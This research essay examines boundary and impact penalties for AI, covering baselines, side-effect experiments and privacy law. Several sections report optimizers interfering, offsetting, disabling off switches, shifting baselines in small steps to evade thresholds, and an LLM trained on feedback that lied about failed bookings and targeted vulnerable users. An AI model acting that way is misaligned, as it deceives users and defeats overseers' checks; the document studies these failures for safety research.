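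In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman explains why he wants to define coercion without relying on rights. He notes that people who argue over whether capitalism is coercive take coercion to be wrong because it undermines freedom. If coercion is defined by rights, they have to settle who has which rights before they can say whether anyone was coerced, so they can't use the charge of coercion to help settle that question. A definition of boundary violation that relies on rights has the same problem.

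### Norms of the setting

The baseline can also come from the norms that people already follow. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum proposed this as a benchmark for judging surveillance in public places in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Her theory is mostly about information that leaves a person, which in Critch's terms is closer to exfiltration than to infiltration, but the same method can be applied to infiltration.

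In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and "transmission principle", the terms on which the information moves. When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to the bank, and the transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A family doctor may share a diagnosis with a specialist but may not sell it to a marketing company, even if the two messages contain the same bits.

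Consent is one of many transmission principles in this theory, along with "in confidence" and "as required by law". Nissenbaum thinks that people who define privacy as control over one's information mistake one part of the right for the whole. Her example of the secret ballot supports this, because secrecy protects democracy as well as the individual voter. A voter who could agree to reveal their ballot could also sell their vote, so the voter's consent shouldn't be enough to permit disclosure.

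Psychiatry has rules of this kind for boundaries in the everyday sense. *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* distinguishes boundary crossings, which lead to productive work in therapy, from boundary violations, which harm patients and exploit their vulnerability. A patient's consent doesn't determine whether an act is a crossing or a violation. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* explains that even when the patient starts an improper interaction, the clinician remains responsible for preventing a violation.

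Even where consent is required, it may not be enough without duties to support it. Patients sign forms before surgery without fully understanding the risks. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that this is acceptable because patients trust the system behind the form, which includes years of training, certification, professional codes and oversight by other doctors. Websites ask for the same kind of consent without such a system, so the agreement alone has to justify what they do. An AI that asked permission before crossing someone's boundary would today be closer to the website, because few such safeguards apply to it.

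Nissenbaum's theory presumes in favour of established norms. When a new flow conflicts with one, she compares how the two affect people's interests, then how they fare against general values such as fairness, and finally how well each serves the purposes of the setting. The new flow can prevail, and she welcomes many that have. Because established norms can be overridden, the theory doesn't have to approve of beating slaves where that is customary, but its judgment in that case rests on the values rather than the norm.

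Nissenbaum accepts that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life, and an AI is likely to produce many flows that no norm covers. Nearly everything then depends on the comparison of values, which the parties will dispute. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique by a legal scholar, predicts that if courts adopted the theory, its complexity would favour data-hungry corporations over the individuals who sue them. A company that deployed an AI would have the same advantage over a person who said the AI had wronged them.

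### Does the boundary still do any work?

Sceptics can argue that the boundary is redundant. The incision and the stabbing may let in the same number of bits, so the crossing can't be what makes only the stabbing wrong, and the robber does wrong without crossing the boundary at all. If consent and duty decide every case, we could drop the information theory and tell the AI to respect consent and do its duty. Zimmerman's worry about coercion makes this objection more serious. If a violation is a crossing that someone had a duty not to make, then telling the AI not to violate boundaries only means telling it not to do what it has a duty not to do.

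The best reply is that we need a boundary to determine which effects require consent. Most of what people do affects others who haven't agreed to it and have no right to be asked. A baker may open a shop across the road from a rival, and a woman may turn down a marriage proposal, however much the rival and the suitor object. If only consent mattered, everyone could veto everything, which is the problem with Gorr's workers who want to be paid for nothing. Lakin's default of "no crossing without agreement" identifies the effects that need permission without using a moral term. An observer can apply it by looking for a crossing and then for an agreement, so it isn't circular, though it may have other faults.

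A boundary also helps to identify whose agreement is needed. Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to pick out the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if an AI can model them so well that it would more naturally see them as characters without choices of their own. The slave case shows why a physical test might help here. The slave's body may count as his owner's under the law, in local custom and in his own predictions. His skin and senses still separate his inside from everyone else's, and an observer can detect this without asking the owner. The test also needs the moral premise that every person's boundary counts, which no measurement of information flow can establish, but that premise is much shorter than a list of rights.

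This defence works well for bodies, but badly for duties to act and for wrongs that reach people through their senses. We can't tell from the body's boundary alone that a doctor owes a patient treatment and a bystander doesn't, or whether something a person hears is a threat or an offer. Contracts and professional rules can fill some of these gaps. An AI that followed only the boundary and its recorded agreements would need a patient's signed consent for surgery, but it could ignore a drowning stranger who had no agreement with it.

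## What each baseline gives an optimizer reason to do

A baseline can yield sensible verdicts on surgeons and jailers and still be dangerous to build into an AI system's objective. A court applies its standard after the event, usually to people who weren't acting with the standard in mind, but training an AI system to keep a penalty low searches for whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour the designers never imagined. So we have to ask what an optimizer, a system that searches for high-scoring actions, would do if its score depended on the baseline. Researchers have studied this question for impact measures, and each simple baseline they tried rewarded something they didn't want.

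### A penalty with two parts

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, set up the problem with her colleagues in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each time step, the system receives:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the system's action aₜ, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, the deviation measure d is how far sₜ₊₁ is from s′ₜ₊₁, and β is the weight of the penalty. Designers can choose the baseline and d separately, so they can vary one at a time to find out which caused a bad result.

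If irreversible changes are penalized, a robot can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. The few seconds it would save by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A simpler rule that banned irreversible changes would also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

The paper compares three deviation measures:

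- **Unreachability** is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.
- **Relative reachability** takes every possible state, finds how much harder it is to reach than it would be from the baseline state, and averages the results. States that have become easier to reach count as zero in the standard version.
- **Attainable utility**, which comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a list of possible goals instead of a list of states. It averages the change in how well the system could achieve each goal.

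Discounted versions of these measures also take account of time. They count a state n steps away as γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1, so even a change that the system can reverse receives some penalty.

### Sushi, vases and boxes

The experiments used gridworlds, small maps of squares on which a simulated robot moves. For each penalty and each map, the experimenters tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best by their own standard, which the robot couldn't observe. They scaled the results so that 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired behaviour. A score of 0 therefore means none of the eight weights solved the problem.

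The first map is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a customer eats a dish of sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The robot earns 50 points for getting to a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, the robot scored 0.8, since it had no particular reason to touch the dish. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so the robot is penalized if the customer eats it, and it avoids the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt. The paper calls this interference. Both inaction baselines avoided it because the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison world.

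On the second map, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world where the robot never moved and the vase broke, so saving the vase counts as a deviation. The robot gets the reward once but is penalized at every later step. With discounted relative reachability, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which the paper calls offsetting. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting if only losses of reachability counted, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible. Every penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline did well on both maps.

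A third map shows that a good baseline isn't enough. The robot has to move a box that blocks its way, and can push it either into a corner, where it stays stuck, or to the right. The robot can't exactly restore the starting state after either push, so unreachability takes its maximum value for both. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, while the other two measures scored close to 1. A boundary test that only recorded whether any infiltration had occurred would have the same defect, because once one bit had got in, an optimizer would face no extra penalty for letting in the next hundred.

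### Keeping other people away

In a boundary version of this example, the customer could be a woman whose friend pours her a glass of wine every Friday. The alcohol affects her brain without going through her senses, so it counts as a boundary crossing. Suppose an AI starts running on a Wednesday and is penalized whenever infiltration rises above that day's level. Friday's wine would trigger the penalty, so the AI has a reason to hide the bottle, even if its only task is to book her train tickets.

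With zero flow as the baseline, the AI also has an incentive to block everything that was already reaching her on the Wednesday, including her medicines and meals. It could lower its penalty by sealing her in a sterile room, and the penalty gives it no reason to feed her. The expected-environment baseline has a similar problem if the AI is penalized for every surprising thing that happens to her. Intercepting the letter from the friend she thought was dead would then lower its penalty by 16.6 bits. A consent baseline would give the AI a reason to get her to agree to things, because her agreement changes the baseline.

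*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty. The system has an incentive to interfere if it can then score better than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

A penalty on total infiltration fails this test, because the AI gains by hiding the bottle even when it has no tickets to book. So does a penalty equal to Infil(φ) − Infil(φ₀), where φ₀ describes the world in which the AI is idle. Hiding the bottle makes that difference negative, which earns the AI a bonus. The penalty passes if negative differences count as zero:

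penalty = max(0, Infil(φ) − Infil(φ₀))

An idle AI then pays nothing, and no other behaviour can do better than that.

A loophole remains once the task reward is added back. Suppose the wine would let in 2 bits, and the AI's task requires 2 other bits to cross the boundary. The AI can then hide the bottle, keep the total at 2 bits, and incur no penalty. Relative reachability closes this kind of loophole by setting gains to zero for each state before averaging, so a gain in one state can't cancel a loss in another.

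*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses the same reasoning to question penalties based on empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between a system's actions and the future state. If a robot replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, its empowerment may be unchanged, so a penalty on lost empowerment wouldn't count the broken vase. Infiltration is also a mutual information, so one influence can replace another undetected. Counting each source separately would help, but some flows, such as the two-part poison, don't divide neatly between sources.

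There is some evidence that a baseline can prevent interference when the penalty is built correctly. Krakovna and colleagues reward a system for staying able to do unknown future tasks in the same surroundings. Without a baseline, their robot interfered by taking the sushi in every episode. When they counted future tasks only to the extent that an idle robot could still have done them, it never did. When they used a neural network to approximate the calculation, as larger problems would require, the robot interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

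### Undoing a welcome influence

Offsetting applies less directly to infiltration. A robot can put a vase back where it was, but an AI that has vaccinated someone can't lower the infiltration already counted. Each time step adds zero or more bits to the total, and later steps don't change what earlier ones added. Reversing the vaccine's effects would require crossing the person's boundary again, which could raise the total but not lower it.

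The problem returns when a welcome influence continues over time. Suppose an AI earns a reward for fitting a diabetic patient with an insulin pump, and the pump's varying doses let in 2 bits a day. Over a year, the patient receives 730 bits more than if the AI had done nothing. The AI can keep the reward and avoid 728 of those bits by disconnecting the pump after the first day. Like the robot with the vase, it has a reason to complete the task and then undo the benefit.

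Part of the problem is the reward. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of the vase map, the robot earned extra points by repeatedly putting the vase on the belt and taking it off. She prevented this by arranging the belt so that the robot could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She has since become less enthusiastic about that test and thinks it would be better to reward the robot for every state in which the vase is intact. Similarly, an AI rewarded for each day the pump works would have a reason to leave it connected.

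### Influences that act later

The stepwise baseline was the most successful in these experiments, but it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break on landing even if the robot does nothing during that step, so the robot gets no penalty for the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what will happen if the robot does nothing from then on. Comparing the forecasts with and without the robot's latest action penalizes the robot when it lets go of the vase.

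Krakovna and colleagues show that rollouts can still fail when a task requires an action with a delayed side effect. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout includes the broken vase as soon as the robot opens the door, so the robot is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to close the door.

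Krakovna gives a more alarming example with a car. The car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then it keeps a constant speed unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The system incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and from then on hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. It has no incentive to brake, and the penalty may even discourage it from braking.

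With relative reachability in its discounted form, the three baselines lead to these behaviours. The first two rows come from experiments and the third from reasoning about the example:

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on its way to a customer | Takes it away | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase rescued from the belt | Leaves it safe | Puts it back to break | Leaves it safe |
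| Door left open to the wind | Closes it | Closes it | Leaves it open |

Each baseline fails in one case. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for a system to undo its own work, including the incentive to clean up after itself.

If an AI has to start a sedative drip for an operation, the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to stop the drip afterwards, which is the infiltration version of the open door problem. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because any further bits from the drip would count against the AI.

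Because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start rather than restarting it at every step. Krakovna suggests two ways to deal with harmful offsetting. One is to keep rewarding the system for as long as the task remains done, as with the insulin pump. The other is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the system earns a reward. The comparison world then includes the rescued vase, but it doesn't include an open door if the robot hasn't yet earned a reward. This second method assumes that the system earns rewards rarely and only for real progress on the task.

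*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to the first fix. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the system ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no clear point at which they are finished. And a system that keeps earning rewards after the task is done has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would lose those rewards. The third objection seems the most serious for the insulin pump, where the AI earns a reward every day.

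Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. They propose using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing a task from other effects. The system could then close the door it had opened only to get to the shop, but leave the vase it had rescued intact. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had no good answer about the right baseline. A nuclear power plant's pollution and the longer lives of people cured of cancer are both consequences of finishing a task. We want the system to clean up the pollution but not to shorten the lives, and it's hard to see how a baseline could separate the two.

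An influence can also build up too slowly for an early check to catch. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser that earns approval in each round. The more a person uses the advice, the more of their behaviour follows it. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy cultivates this reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A limit on influence certified once, at deployment, doesn't capture this difference. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance. Measuring infiltration wouldn't help here, because advice arrives through perception and counts as zero bits throughout.

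### Helpers, self-restraint and the off switch

An optimizer could also avoid a penalty by building a subagent to act for it. In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this completely defeats the basic stepwise baseline. Once the optimizer has built the subagent, each later action it takes is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

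Krakovna replied that inaction rollouts include the helper's future behaviour, so the AI is penalised for the helper's effects when it builds the helper. Armstrong answered that rollouts only turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the helper is built. Whether this is enough depends on whether the measure is defined in terms of the AI itself. Attainable utility is, because it measures what the AI could achieve. If a helper learns to teleport across the map, the AI's own abilities may not change, so the penalty can miss the helper's new ability. A measure of the world defined without reference to the AI doesn't have this gap under the inaction baseline.

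Infiltration measures what enters a person, regardless of who sends it. This is an advantage, but it conflicts with the best way of preventing interference. To stop an AI from hiding the friend's wine, we would like to count only bits that come from the AI. But the AI could then hire somebody to cross the boundary for it. We could also count everything done on the AI's behalf, but then we would again have to decide who caused what.

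Armstrong also found that an impact penalty can lead a system to restrict its own future actions. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button 8 steps away and incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The direct route passes close to the red button, and a detour of 46 steps stays further away. The robot can also block itself from moving south for a long time without directly losing any reward, which puts the red button out of reach. It incurs one penalty for losing that ability and then takes the direct route without further penalties.

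Using Armstrong's formulas with a reward of 2 for the blue button, a value of 1 for the red button, a discount factor of 0.8 and a block of 40 turns, the scores are:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct route | −0.27 |
| Detour | −0.42 |
| Standing still | 0 |
| Blocking itself, then the direct route | 0.13 |

The robot would never have pressed the red button, so it gives up the ability to do so purely to reduce the penalty. Armstrong calls this dynamic inconsistency, because the robot's present preferences conflict with those it would have later. Similar tricks work with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the direct route does better than blocking, so the incentive doesn't always arise.

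*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* concludes that maximising a reward isn't enough to make a system consistent over time in practice. A commenter replied that an action may never be free in this way, and that leaving it out of the model of the environment is a separate mistake. The issue seems minor for infiltration, which depends on what actually gets in, because the trick works on penalties for what a system could do. A penalty based on channel capacity might reward an AI for restricting its own actions, but we would probably welcome that.

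Penalties on ability also affect how a system responds to being switched off. One suggestion for the car example was to compare each outcome with the current state, because hitting a pedestrian changes the present much more than braking does. But shutdown would also be a very large change, since it removes all of a running AI's options, so the AI would have a strong reason to prevent it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* found a related problem with the inaction baseline. In its experiments, robots disabled their off switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when it counted changes in either direction.

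Switching off an AI doesn't usually cause anything to flow into anyone, so an infiltration penalty gives it no general incentive to resist shutdown. But if a zero-flow penalty counts what happens after shutdown, an AI that has been keeping the wine from the woman has a reason to stay on.

### Penalties in newer systems

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied these ideas to new settings without settling which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests cases where avoiding side effects conflicts with rescuing someone. Its maps are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. On one map, the vat stands on the robot's shortest route, and a robot with no penalty smashed it and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, only because the vat was in the way. Adding a side-effect penalty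 reduced this rate to 0.3%, and keeping the penalty while adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8%.

This supports Dalrymple's view that an AI needs positive goals as well as prohibitions. An AI with only an infiltration penalty would have a similar reason to withhold an emergency injection.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a penalty modelled on attainable utility to control language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or deferring. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. Its weight, λ, changes after every action:

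λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the action, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and a violation counts as a loss of 1, each violation raises λ by 0.95η and each clean action lowers it by 0.05η. It takes 19 clean actions to offset one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate near one in 20. In tests on software repair, weaker overseers constrained a stronger model that was deliberately misaligned. In text games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the reward.

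This is good evidence that designers don't have to guess the weight in advance. But it doesn't supply a standard for boundaries, because someone has to report after each action whether a violation occurred. Comparing each step with a cautious alternative also resembles the stepwise baseline, so it catches delayed effects only if overseers foresee them.

Doing nothing can be unsafe. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing, so a system compared with inaction receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues regard the design of a safe baseline for such tasks as an open problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes one possibility, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of a system that always delegates to a human. This baseline avoids the crash if the human is ready to drive.

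*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces the penalty with a reward for increasing people's power to achieve their goals. But its results suggest that an AI trained this way might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it. Designers still need to check what an optimizer would do to get a reward, even when the reward is for something good for people.

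### Scoring states and scoring flows

These results carry over only partly, because impact measures compare states of the world, while infiltration measures how strongly one set of variables depends on another. Some of the differences favour infiltration. Relative reachability and attainable utility protect people indirectly, since, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the options they preserve are the agent's own. If an AI harms a stranger whom it will never meet or need, its options may hardly change. Infiltration is measured at the stranger's boundary, so it can register the harm.

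Penalizing infiltration should also work better in chaotic environments. Lindner and colleagues note that in such environments, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline. Moving a chair may eventually change the weather, so a penalty on changed states either paralyses the system or has to be too weak to prevent real damage. Whether it rains on Tuesday or Wednesday matters much less for infiltration, as long as about the same amount of information gets into people either way.

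To deal with chaos, Lindner and colleagues return to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single histories, which is close to how infiltration already works. But Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to compare single histories. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. Comparing only probabilities would miss an AI that stops the person from knocking over the vase but breaks it one time in ten, because the vase would be as likely to break as before. To catch the AI, we would need to know what the person would have done on each occasion. Krakovna and colleagues can do this in a simulator by fixing the random numbers, but they don't know how to do it in the real world.

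Neither approach measures harm directly. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, which gives it a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the other reaction's waste is oxygen. An infiltration penalty similarly favours a poison that transmits 1 bit over a medicine that transmits 2. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. Critch's main argument for boundaries was that observers can detect them without such information. If Krakovna's point also applies to boundaries, they lose that advantage once a designer turns infiltration into an objective.

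Penalizing infiltration can also give an AI a reason to intrude more often. Intruding every day produces no infiltration, so an AI that intrudes on some days could lower its penalty by intruding on all of them. Impact measures that compare states don't create this incentive, because they can detect that a sedated person is in a different state from an unsedated one, however regular the doses are. Dalrymple's excess error removes the incentive, but subtracting the infiltration that would occur if the AI were idle doesn't, because both amounts are zero when the AI intrudes daily.

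## Whether an optimizer can move the baseline

A penalty on boundary violations compares a flow with a baseline, so an optimizer can lower the penalty by changing the baseline instead of the flow. For example, an AI could intrude every day, which brings measured infiltration to zero. It could also get people used to its intrusions, influence what they agree to, or arrange for an intrusion to continue when the AI does nothing. The measured violation would shrink even though people would suffer as much intrusion as before, or more.

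### Ninety-eight small steps

Suppose an AI wants to raise the intruder's rate in the one-bit example from 1 day in 100 to 99 days in 100. Its penalty is the divergence between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that a reference model predicts. If the designers keep the model they fitted at the start, the divergence at the end is:

D(0.99 ‖ 0.01) = 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.50 bits

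Suppose the designers refit the model after every change, so that it always describes the agent as it was one step earlier. The AI raises the rate from 1% to 99%, one percentage point at a time. The step from 1% to 2% measures 0.0056 bits, the most of any step, and the step from 50% to 51% measures only 0.0003. All 98 steps add up to about 0.07 bits.

That equals the direct divergence divided by the number of steps, and the same holds for any climb in equal steps from a rate a to 1 − a. For two neighbouring rates, the divergences in the two directions add up to the step size times the change in the log odds. Over a symmetrical climb, the two directions contribute equally, so the upward steps account for half of the combined sum. Steps a tenth as large would therefore bring the upward total down to about 0.007 bits. By taking small enough steps, an AI could stay under any threshold the designers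 set.

But Dalrymple's excess error consists of divergence and infiltration, and refitting doesn't hide infiltration. Infiltration rises from 0.08 bits a day to 1 bit when the intruder comes on half the days, then falls back to 0.08. An AI that spent one day at each rate would accumulate about 72 bits of it.

So the AI's climb does add error, but only once. After the rate reaches 99%, the excess error is about 29 bits a year under a refitted model, compared with about 2,400 under the original model. The slow climb is also harder to notice. A sudden jump to 99% would produce 6.58 bits on the first day, whereas the climb never produces much more than 1 bit a day.

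Retraining can move the baseline for a quantilizer too. In the earlier example, selection raised the worst-case share of manipulative messages from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the designers then treat the AI's own messages as the new sample of ordinary ones, the AI can stay within the tenfold limit each round while the worst case rises to one in 10 and then to every message.

### Choosing what counts as doing nothing

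An optimizer can exploit the stepwise inaction baseline if it has any control over its own default. An AI that manages medicines in a care home could add a nightly sedative to the schedule on Monday and count as doing nothing from Tuesday on. An AI that helps write a hospital's treatment guidelines could similarly exploit a duty baseline by making its preferred treatment the default.

The AI could also make inaction worse. If the care home's nurses leave because the AI has taken over their work, switching it off tonight would put the residents in danger, so almost anything it does would look good by comparison. A baseline in which the AI was never switched on avoids this problem, because the nurses would still be there.

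In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a condition that would exclude such moves. They study how to stop a system from using some part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as a means to its goal. Their method replaces the actual state of that part with a default, which must not depend on anything the system's action influences. The sedative schedule fails this condition because the AI wrote it.

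### Recommenders that change what people like

Recommender systems provide some experimental evidence about moving baselines. A recommender is usually scored on engagement, such as clicks, and it can raise that score by showing people what they like or by shifting their tastes toward things that are easier to supply. Engagement depends on people's current preferences, so a recommender that completely changed someone's tastes could still score well.

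Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the system to satisfy. They judged each recommender's choices by the users' current preferences and by two baselines. One was the users' initial preferences. The other was their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed if the recommender had chosen at random. These are the average scores over 1,000 simulated users' histories:

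| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement changed users' tastes and then showed them items they liked. But those users would have valued the same items negatively if their tastes had developed naturally. Adding the two baselines to the recommender's objective reduced engagement by about 30% and made its choices far better by both baselines. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted people's tastes, though less strongly, so a system can move a baseline without planning ahead.

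Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward shifting users' preferences, so their results don't estimate how often commercial recommenders shift preferences. The results do show that comparison against a fixed baseline can reveal a shift that isn't apparent from users' own satisfaction.

### Approval that the system has shaped

A thumbs-up is often the nearest thing to consent that an AI system records. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations, but after a few rounds of training on the ratings, it behaved badly in several ways.

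In one setting, the model fails to book a ticket, but the user can't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, a user is considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and might rate the rest of the conversation more highly, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

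A consent baseline would work badly here, because the users made their own decisions and approved of the conversation, even though the model had chosen what they knew when they decided. Counting bits would work no better, because the definition of infiltration excludes information that arrives through perception.

The model also learned which users to manipulate. Williams and colleagues set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model came to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

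Averaging can hide a large change caused by this kind of targeting. Suppose an AI raises the rate of intrusion from 1% to 99% for one person in 50 and leaves everyone else at 1%. The population's rate rises only to about 3%, a divergence of 0.018 bits from the old rate, while the divergence for each person targeted is 6.50 bits. A boundary belongs to one person, so a baseline that pools people's experiences can miss the violation almost completely.

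Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, though, filtering stopped the model from lying but taught it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

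When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always said the harmful advice was for the user's own good. Asking a system whether it obtained someone's agreement fairly is therefore a weak safeguard.

The results also held for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real people took part, and all the models are small by today's standards, so the results are evidence of what training on approval can produce, not of how common it is in current products. The results are still worrying, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the training method was simple.

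### Privacy expectations in American law

A baseline can also erode without an optimizer. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, courts have generally asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Tokson (2019) describes this as one of the most widely disparaged tests in American law and calls it tautological. The test is circular because the privacy people can reasonably expect depends partly on what courts already protect.

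Police without a warrant asked a telephone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a search. The Court reasoned that callers know the company can record the numbers they dial, so they probably don't expect them to stay secret, and that any such expectation would not be reasonable.

Justice Marshall objected that this reasoning would let the government decide how much protection people have. Officials could announce that they would monitor random samples of letters and phone calls, and everybody would then be on notice. In footnote 5, the majority conceded only that a "normative inquiry would be proper" in some circumstances. Marshall thought the inquiry should always be normative, based on the risks people should have to accept in a free society rather than those they have learned to expect.

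Technology can lower expectations too. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house to measure the heat escaping from it. But *What Were They Smoking?* (2003), a law journal's commentary on the case, quotes a condition in the holding, that the device "is not in general public use". If thermal imagers became common in households, the same act might no longer count as a search.

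The U.S. Supreme Court returned to these problems in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google's records of phones near the bank, including about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, five of them because people can reasonably expect privacy in their phones' location records. The majority wrote that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government.

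Several of the arguments in *Chatrie* concern ways of moving a baseline:

- **Popularity.** The government argued that using Google's location service was a free choice, because only about a third of account holders had turned it on. It accepted that the case would be much closer if 80% had. The majority asked whether users would then lose their protection when a popular feature went out of fashion. Under *Kyllo*'s condition, popularity works the other way, since protection could shrink as more people buy the device.
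- **Shaped consent.** Google prompted people repeatedly to turn the service on, and warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. The prompt didn't explain how often Google would record their location. The majority doubted that people who agreed in these circumstances had shared their movements in any normal sense.
- **Resetting the clock.** The government wanted short periods of tracking to be exempt. The majority asked what would stop an officer with a six-hour limit from requesting 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If the count restarts with every request, an officer can track someone almost all day without exceeding the limit, much as the AI can reach 99% in steps of one point.

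These cases support Marshall's worry about a purely descriptive baseline. They also suggest that people can notice the erosion and resist it, though the Court took decades to do so for location data. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy that people do expect or the privacy they should expect. An AI system's designers would have to settle that question before writing the penalty.

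### Freezing the baseline

The obvious defence is to fix the baseline before deployment and never refit it. The AI that raises the rate one point at a time then gains nothing from being gradual, because each new rate is compared with the original 1%.

The main drawback of a frozen baseline is that it becomes outdated. Suppose that, in the model, something enters a person's body without passing through their senses on 1 day in 100. A new daily injection for a common disease then becomes available, and 30% of people choose to take it. Average excess error rises to about 2 bits per person per day, nearly a third of what a daily intruder produces. An AI that helps to supply the drug would receive a large penalty for a change that people want, so it would have a reason to keep them on older treatments.

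Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with using people's initial preferences as the baseline. A system that followed that baseline blindly would try to stop people's tastes from changing at all.

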